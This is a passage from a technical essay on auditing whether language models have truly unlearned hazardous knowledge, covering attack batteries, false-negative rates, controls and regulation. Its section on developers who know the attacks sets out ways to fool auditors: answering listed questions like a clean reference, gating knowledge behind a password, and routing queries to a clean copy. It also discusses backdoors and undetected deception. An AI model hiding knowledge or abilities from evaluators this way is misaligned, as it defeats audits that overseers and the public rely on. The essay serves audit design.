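Their largest pools had 20 models each, so at α = 0.05 the test needed at least 400 arrangements. Four facts of each kind give only 70. They switched to 16 never-taught facts, which give 4,845.

They could have used fewer never-taught facts. Eight give 495 arrangements, which is enough, while seven give 330, which is enough only for the smaller pools of 16 models. With equal numbers of both kinds of fact, they would have needed six of each.

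Meeting the condition means only that the test can flag a model whose losses are low enough, so the test may still have little power. An auditor who checks the test on a single positive control may also miss that it can't flag any model after correction. With m = n = 4, the smallest possible p-value is 0.014, which is low enough to flag a control tested alone at 0.05 but not one in a pool of 20, where the threshold is 0.0025. Controls therefore have to go through the same correction as the models under audit.

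### Two published figures that measure something else

Some unlearning studies report power or error rates that look like detection power but measure something else. Yu and colleagues, for example, ask 200 questions with each of three random seeds, 600 in all, and compare the share that leak before and after unlearning. They calculate that this many questions gives their test a power above 0.95 to detect a 30% relative fall in the leak rate, at a significance level of 0.05 and assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the paired results.

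This is the chance of detecting that unlearning made a difference, such as a drop in the leak rate from 60% to 42%. It doesn't measure how often their six-channel reading would miss a secret the model still holds. The figure also describes one model at a time, because the unit of analysis is the question.

Their results do hint at the missing number. They fine-tuned three models on the personal details and, before any unlearning, gave them multiple-choice questions with four options. All three models answered every question correctly, yet the agents built on them leaked the details on only 44% to 70% of queries. Picking the right option is easier than producing a date of birth unprompted, but the gap suggests that the agent test misses much of what the weights contain. Yu and colleagues call their leak rates a lower bound because the test uses a fixed set of questions, with no follow-up on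 clues.

They also apply something close to a positive control. If a model leaks on fewer than 10% of queries before unlearning, they exclude that combination of model and storage place from scoring. Mistral-7B leaked only 5% of details placed in its prompt, so any unlearning method would have looked effective in that case.

The NeurIPS competition's score comes closer to an audit's error rates. The contestants had to make an image classifier, trained to guess people's ages from photographs, forget about 2% of its training images. For each forgotten image, Triantafillou and colleagues compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones, and tried many simple attacks that guess from the output which kind of model it came from. Let M be the share of unlearned models that an attack takes for retrained ones, and F the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned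 ones. Then

ε = max{ log((1 − δ − M) ÷ F), log((1 − δ − F) ÷ M) },

where δ is a small allowance fixed in advance. The score keeps the largest ε that any attack achieves, because good unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack. An ε near zero means that no attack could tell the two kinds of model apart.

If an attack has M = 20% and F = 10%, and δ is negligible, the two ratios are 8 and 4.5, so ε = log 8 ≈ 2.08. The 8 is the likelihood ratio of a success, and the 4.5 is one divided by the likelihood ratio of a null. So ε is built from the same quantities as the reading of an audit. (Triantafillou and colleagues label the errors the other way round from a recovery audit. Their "false negative" is F, a retrained model that the attack calls unlearned. The formula is symmetrical, so ε comes out the same.)

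The score differs in that it compares retrained models with unlearned ones, and nobody knows beforehand whether an unlearned model still holds any influence of the images. A small ε could mean that the unlearning was good or that all the attacks were weak. An auditor could tell which by repeating the calculation with the original models in place of the unlearned ones, which would show how large ε gets when that influence is certainly there.

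The competition also shows why it matters whether the models are independent samples. To save compute, the organisers produced all 512 unlearned models from a single original. When they later repeated the evaluation with a fresh original for each, most scores barely changed, but the single-original evaluation had underestimated one of the top methods, which adds no random noise of its own. Fully independent samples take a lot of compute, since 20 repetitions with 1,024 models of each kind would require 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones.

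### What regulators ask for

Someone who asks a company to delete their data, or a regulator checking that it did so, faces much the same problem as an auditor of hazardous knowledge. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation that cover AI models. The guidelines ask organisations to document their tests of whether anyone could identify individuals from the data or the model.

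Brännvall and colleagues argue that the guidelines leave out how to validate such a test by showing in advance what it can and cannot detect. They want each test to be reported with its detection limit (the smallest leak it reliably finds), bias and uncertainty, all measured on cases where the leakage is known.

Their worked example is a membership inference attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Run on 1,000 training records, it should flag about one by chance, and at least four flags are needed for the result to be statistically different from chance. If the attack catches every leaking record, the test can reliably detect a leak that affects about seven people in 1,000. If it catches half of them, the leak has to affect about 14 people in 1,000 to be reliably detected, and if it catches a tenth, about 68. The detection limit therefore depends on a positive control, because nobody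 can know which case applies without running the attack on records that are known to leak. The draft guidelines, however, require the risk to be insignificant for every individual.

Other regulators already set such requirements. As Brännvall and colleagues note, EU rules on drug residues in food-producing animals allow a laboratory to use a screening method only if it passes no more than 5% of samples that break the limit. By the calculation above, showing with 95% confidence that a method meets this cap on the false-negative rate takes 59 contaminated samples without a miss. When banks model their own market risk, supervisors judge each model by how often losses exceed its forecast in 250 observations. No cut-off catches most bad models without also rejecting good ones, so the rules define a middle zone in which the supervisor asks for more information.

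Data protection guidance is less exact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks agencies to document that they validated their tests for the purpose, but doesn't explain how. The UK Information Commissioner requires a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person tries to identify people from the data, but doesn't address how to validate it. The European board warned in an earlier opinion that success against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

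None of the data protection texts that Brännvall and colleagues reviewed requires a false-negative rate or explains how to measure one. Their review doesn't cover hazardous knowledge or the system cards that AI developers publish with new models, so it doesn't show whether any developer has reported such a rate. In research on unlearning, Yang and Yeung's result of 12 misses in 45 comes close to what an audit would need, but they tested only small models and didn't use a relearning attack.

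### A model statement

An audit report could state a null result together with the battery's error rates. The example below is invented, and its limits are 95% upper limits calculated as if the controls were independent.

> No attack in the battery recovered the removed biology from the unlearned model. The auditors fixed the attacks, thresholds and number of controls in advance, and measured the error rates on controls they had not used for tuning. The battery missed the knowledge in 0 of 59 models with planted facts (upper limit 5%) and in 6 of 60 models that hide the knowledge (10%, upper limit 19%). Of 40 partially unlearned models, it detected the knowledge in 22 and missed it in 10, and the other 8 were undetermined, so the false-negative rate for this group is between 31% and 45%, with an upper limit of 59%. The battery detects a model 90% of the time if the model keeps at least 65%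 of the knowledge, and the upper limit on that share is 80%. It falsely detected knowledge in 2 of 60 models that never had it (3%, upper limit 10%). Each model received fine-tuning at six learning rates for up to ten epochs, and 3,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 prompts. The auditors had the weights and the original checkpoint.

The classes of control need separate lines because a single average would be misleading. Counting the undetermined models as misses, the battery missed 24 of 159 controls, or 15%, but that figure would have been far lower with more planted models and fewer partially unlearned ones. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case of the same problem in privacy testing. An attack identified 4% of all training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

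The attack budget belongs alongside the false-negative rate because detection power depends on it. In an earlier study by Brännvall and colleagues, a membership inference attack identified 12.9% of training records when it compared the target with 64 other models trained for the purpose. With eight such models, the same attack identified between 2.7% and 9.2%, depending on the statistical method. A false-negative rate measured with a large budget is therefore a poor guide to how much an audit with a small budget would miss.

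A reader can use the upper limits to work out how much weight to give the null result. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the model still held the knowledge would reach very different conclusions depending on which kind of control the model most resembles.

| If the unlearned model is most like ... | Highest false-negative rate | Probability that it holds the knowledge, after the null |
|---|---|---|
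| a model with planted facts | 5% | 32% |
| a model that hides the knowledge | 19% | 64% |
| a partially unlearned model | 59% | 85% |

Using the upper limit instead of the estimate is cautious, and metrologists do something similar when they set the limit for accepting a product a little inside the permitted range. It also gives auditors a reason to build more controls, since the limit moves closer to the estimate as the number of controls grows. How low the probability must be before a developer releases the model is not a statistical question. Brännvall and colleagues, writing about privacy, likewise leave the acceptable level of risk to the law, but they want the testers to be sufficiently independent of the release decision.

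## Whether the measured rate applies to the audited model

A false-negative rate measured on the controls applies to the audited model only if any knowledge that model still has is held in much the same way as in the controls. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the audited model may no longer have the knowledge. But an auditor can calculate how much doubt about the assumption would weaken the audit's conclusion.

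Suppose that a battery misses 5% of its controls, and that the auditor is 80% confident that the audited model, if it holds the knowledge, resembles them. Otherwise the model hides the knowledge in some unfamiliar way and the battery misses it 80% of the time. The false-negative rate for the audited model is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20,

which is four times the measured rate. The table repeats the sum for other levels of confidence, for a reader who was 90% sure beforehand that the knowledge was there and a battery with a false-positive rate of 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

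| Confidence that the controls resemble the model | False-negative rate for the model | Probability that it holds the knowledge, after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 32% |
| 95% | 9% | 45% |
| 80% | 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 43% | 80% |

More controls of the same kind would hardly help. At 80% confidence that the measured rate applies to the audited model, even a battery that never missed a control would have a false-negative rate of 16%.

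### Severe cases and mild ones

Diagnostic tests can have the same problem, which medical researchers call spectrum bias. A cancer test may find nearly every large tumour but miss many small ones. If researchers validate it on patients with advanced disease and doctors then use it to screen people who feel well, it will miss far more cases than the validation suggested.

Suppose the test finds 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones, to use invented numbers. In a validation group where 90 of 100 cancers are advanced, it finds 90.5% of the cancers. In a screening programme where 20 of 100 are advanced, it finds 59%.

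Models that hold their knowledge openly, such as the original checkpoint or a model with planted facts, are like the advanced cases in a screening programme. Yang and Yeung's screen flagged all 45 of these models, but far fewer of the models that suppressed the same facts. An audit will see even fewer advanced cases than a screening programme does, because the developer will normally have checked beforehand that the model no longer answers the questions. Detection power on open knowledge therefore describes a kind of model that the auditor will not normally meet.

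### A different unlearning method

Feng and colleagues ran a small experiment on how an attack depends on the way a model was unlearned. They unlearned one model with NPO on multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, and another with RMU on running text about biology. They then fine-tuned each model on retain-set data, separately in each format, which gave four relearned models. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

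An attack that uses multiple-choice questions will probably look stronger on controls unlearned with such questions than on a model unlearned with journal papers. If the auditor doesn't know what the developer used, the battery should include both formats. A mismatch doesn't always make the attack fail. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts with plain sentences, attacked with multiple-choice questions and still recovered most of the knowledge.

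The experiment can't separate the effect of the unlearning data's format from that of the unlearning method, because the NPO model was unlearned on questions and the RMU model on running text. RMU models might respond faster to running text whatever format they were unlearned on. Unlearning two more models, one with NPO on text and one with RMU on questions, would separate the two effects.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a 2025 benchmark study, compares the same two methods under several attacks. It scores the model on the forgotten material after each attack, so a higher score means that the attack recovered more.

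| Attack | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on a test of whether one sentence implies another | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Rounding the weights to four bits | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Relearning on related data | 0.79 | 0.69 |

An auditor who measured the first three attacks on NPO controls would expect them to work on an RMU model, where they recovered much less. The RMU model doesn't seem to have held less knowledge, because relearning on related data got more out of it than out of the NPO model. (Some of that could be teaching, which only a negative control would reveal.)

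An attack can also look weaker on the controls than it would be on the audited model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a password-locked model on a subject that wasn't locked did little to unlock it. But fine-tuning on ten harmless examples was enough to undo RMU on Zephyr-7B. An auditor who had tested only password-locked models might have left that attack out of the audit.

Even the same method can behave differently at another setting. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min on an open image-and-text model. KL Min keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's during unlearning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min did far better than RMU. A control therefore has to use the developer's settings and data as well as the same method.

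### Knowledge from another stage of training

Most planted facts enter a model through fine-tuning, whereas hazardous knowledge enters through pretraining. Deeb and Roger's experiment with random birthdays suggested that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for Llama2-7B across five unlearning methods. It compared celebrities, whom the model knew from pretraining, with invented people added by fine-tuning, using the same number of questions for each person.

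How often the model saw a fact also matters. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 fictitious biographies and on questions about some of the people. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They then unlearned only the questions and answers, and tested whether the model could still finish a sentence from the biography, such as one that stops before naming the person's employer.

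In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the questions below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies, but the model still completed the frequent biographies about 20 points better than the rare ones. When the researchers instead trained the models to answer "I don't know", completion never fell below 98% for either group. Sentence completion is an easy extraction attack, and its power evidently depends on both the unlearning method and the frequency of the fact.

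They found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data anyone can search. Facts such as the capitals of often-mentioned countries were harder to unlearn than facts that occurred at most a hundredth as often in that data.

Instructions for making a weapon are presumably much rarer on the web than the capital of France. If so, an auditor who measures power on common facts will overestimate the attack's power on hazardous ones, because more of a common fact survives for the attack to find. The auditor could count how often the hazardous facts occur in the pretraining data and choose control facts with similar counts. This requires access to the data, which developers have but outside auditors usually don't.

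Models also differ in how deeply the knowledge is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found their models harder to unlock when they had locked them from scratch or used more data to lock them by fine-tuning. If a developer unlearns for longer than the auditor did when building the controls, recovering the knowledge from the developer's model may take a larger attack.

### A larger model

Most controls are small open models with about 0.4 to 9 billion parameters. Yang and Yeung leave larger instruction-tuned models to future work. Recent evidence on model size is mostly about how much knowledge remains, which is related to but different from the power of an attack.

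Among models that haven't undergone unlearning, larger ones are easier to extract knowledge from. *RECAP* (2025) tested several methods of extracting book text from commercial models. All of them worked better on larger models, and much better on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4.1 Nano.

Studies disagree about how model size affects what remains after unlearning. When Krishnan and colleagues increased model size from 20 million to 210 million parameters, gradient ascent suppressed answers to questions more effectively but left more of the biographies intact. An auditor who asked questions would therefore miss more in a larger model, while one who prompted it to finish sentences would find more. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that larger Qwen models retained more unwanted knowledge on all three kinds of test it used. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin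 Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, for two methods, scores on the forget set were in a similar range at every size, although the larger models had memorised more beforehand.

Work on other kinds of attack doesn't settle the question either. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models resisted GCG better on some tasks but not on others. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews the evidence for several safety problems and finds trends in both directions. One preprint in that review suggests that detection can improve with size. In the Llama 3 family, the share of deception that went undetected when a lie detector supervised training fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

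Canale also planted backdoors in Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that only a trigger phrase sets off, so it resembles a password lock. When the trigger was known, fine-tuning removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but ordinary safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. The results were too unclear to show how the effort grows with model size. Removing a behaviour is a different task from recovering knowledge, but in both cases the tester may not know what input brings out the hidden behaviour or knowledge.

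Extrapolating from small controls is risky even when the trend looks smooth. Canale proves that if an effort is a sum of power laws in model size, a fit on small models underestimates how fast it grows in large ones. The proof concerns the effort of correcting a model's faults, but the arithmetic would be the same for the effort of an attack. Suppose the number of fine-tuning examples an attack needs is

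100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5,

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. (The formula is invented.) At 1 billion the attack needs 101 examples and at 10 billion it needs 348. A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic plot predicts about 4,100 examples at a trillion parameters. The formula gives about 34,800, because the second term, which hardly counts in the small models, has taken over. An auditor who set the budget by the fit would stop at an eighth of what the attack needs.

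Model size also affects how well planting works. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured how many of 200 documents Llama models could reproduce exactly after further training on them. After up to six passes, models of 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67% after six. The same planting recipe will therefore produce a different control in a large model than in a small one, so the recipe should specify how well the model has learned the facts instead of how many times it saw them. The planted text also has to be new to the model. The 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce more than 10% of the comparison documents before the experiment began.

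### A developer who knows the attacks

Greenblatt and colleagues note that an AI company might hide a model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. They didn't try to simulate this, so their success rates don't cover it. They also point out that such a company could train the model to resist fine-tuning.

Against an auditor who can only ask questions, a determined developer can always win. Yang and Yeung refer to this as a finite-query impossibility argument. One way to set it out is as follows:

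1. The auditor's verdict depends only on the model's answers to some finite list of questions.
2. A fair test has to pass the retrained reference, which never had the knowledge.
3. The developer builds a model that gives the reference's answers to every question on the list and the original checkpoint's answers to everything else.
4. The auditor sees exactly the answers that the reference would have given, so this model passes too, although it holds all the knowledge.

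A longer list of questions doesn't help, because the developer can build another such model for it. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help either if the auditor follows a fixed rule that the developer knows, because the model's answers will lead the auditor through the same questions as the reference's would. Yang and Yeung's router, which sends questions on the forgotten subjects to a clean copy, is a rough version of this trick, and it sometimes got past their screen.

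Random questions make it harder for a developer to hide knowledge from an audit, because the developer can't prepare for each one. But the model could still output the knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token passwords with a vocabulary of 32,000, so a million random guesses would almost certainly fail. Anyone with the password could get the knowledge, even though ordinary users couldn't.

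Yang and Yeung limit the argument to auditors who can only query the model and have no retrained reference, and to cases where the model could have been built in any way. They say it doesn't rule out certifying a model when the auditor has the weights, knows how the developer trained it, or can assume the method comes from a restricted class. They also leave random and adaptive questioning open.

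Yang and Yeung restrict their test to "methods-as-produced", meaning models that came out of an unlearning method without anyone designing them to pass. One reason is that some suppressed models beat the full battery by luck. Every model had the same fixed penalty on the forbidden answers, and a developer who tuned the penalty for each model wouldn't need luck. Another reason is that a developer could train a model to score well on the round-trip test. Yang and Yeung call this the most natural attack on their method and haven't tested it.

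A developer can get the same result without meaning to cheat. Suppose an unlearning method never removes anything, and a public battery detects the leftover knowledge 90% of the time. The developer tries 20 settings and releases the first model that passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Similar settings will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that chance, but the published 10% miss rate no longer applies to the released model. The developer should report how many versions it tested. Auditors can also keep some attacks secret, as the organisers of the NeurIPS unlearning competition did, although outsiders can't check those attacks until the auditors release them.

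### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make controls from the audited model itself. The auditor plants facts in the original checkpoint and has the developer unlearn them with the same method, settings and data format as the real knowledge. Because the claim concerns one model, each copy of that checkpoint can count as a separate trial. If the attack had no misses across 59 copies, the upper limit on the false-negative rate would fall to 5%. The 59 rounds of planting and unlearning would take far less compute than pretraining, but they need the developer's full cooperation.

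Some of the copies may really have lost the facts, so the auditor also needs independent evidence that each copy still holds them. Deeb and Roger got this evidence by freezing the layers that had learned the facts, but restricting the developer's method to the remaining layers changes it somewhat. Researchers have tried versions of this remedy on small models, including Deeb and Roger's frozen model and the 820 unlearned models in Yang and Yeung's testbed, but using it to audit a commercial model is still only a proposal.

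A second option is to build several classes of control and report the worst. If the audited model hides its knowledge in one of those ways, or the auditor isn't sure which, the false-negative rate is a weighted average of the rates for the classes,

β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₖβₖ,

with weights that add up to 1. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst class gives a safe limit without anyone having to know the weights. The limit doesn't need a correction for having tested several classes, because the highest of the upper limits is at least as high as the one for the truly worst class. The price is more controls: three classes at 59 each come to 177.

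Yang and Yeung have done much of this by reporting each way of hiding the facts separately. The proposal to quote the worst class as the headline figure has a drawback. Their screen missed 62% of the models with suppressed answers, and at that rate almost no null result would count as evidence that the facts are gone, even if the developer had never considered suppressing answers. Somebody has to judge which classes are plausible, and a method of hiding that nobody thought of could still have a higher miss rate than any of them.

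Auditors can also measure how a battery copes with an unfamiliar unlearning method:

1. Collect controls made with several unlearning methods, each with independent evidence that the knowledge is still there.
2. Set one method aside, and choose the attacks, their settings and the thresholds using only the others.
3. Run the finished battery on the method set aside and record its detection power.
4. Repeat until every method has had its turn, and report the lowest result along with the average.

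Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery tuned on all four available methods detects 90% of their models, but detects 88%, 85%, 80% and 40% when each method in turn is left out of the tuning. The 40% is a much better guide than the 90% to what might happen with next year's method. But four methods are few. If a new method is no different in kind from them, there is still a one in five chance that its detection rate will be lower than all four, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 methods. This reasoning doesn't cover a method designed to evade the attacks.

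Yang and Yeung did something similar for model families by fixing their rule before evaluating it on held-out families. Doing the same for unlearning methods is a proposal, because none of the results above comes from such a test. Most of the extra work would be repeating the tuning for each method. That might be worthwhile, since GCG had to be redesigned before it worked on a model unlearned with RMU.

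### Whether an imperfect rate is better than none

The argument against publishing a rate from imperfect controls is that people will trust it too much. "The battery misses 5% of cases" sounds more reassuring than "we found nothing", and people quoting the figure could easily leave out the condition about the controls. Developers would also have a reason to choose easy controls, particularly if a regulator required a certain rate to pass. The error could also go in either direction. Feng and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked.

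The case for publishing the rate is that without it, readers who see that several attacks failed will often assume that those attacks usually work. Even easy controls can expose a bad battery of attacks. Attacks that miss knowledge a model holds openly are very unlikely to find it when the model hides it, so the rate measured on open controls is usually a ceiling on the rate for hidden knowledge. An auditor who finds a ceiling of 40% can stop there, because better controls are unlikely to show that the battery is adequate.

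The ceiling does not always hold. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer a WMDP question correctly. When the model had to write the answer out, the search succeeded more often on a model unlearned with NPO than on the original. An auditor would have to treat a ceiling measured on the original as provisional, at least for attacks like this.

An imperfect rate seems worth publishing if the auditor names the class of control in the same sentence and uses a rate from open controls only to reject a battery. Readers can then decide how much to discount the rate. In the first table, a reader who gives the controls only even odds of resembling the model still lowers the probability that the knowledge remains from 90% to 80% after a null result. A developer who thinks this small change should be larger would have to explain why the controls resemble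 the model.
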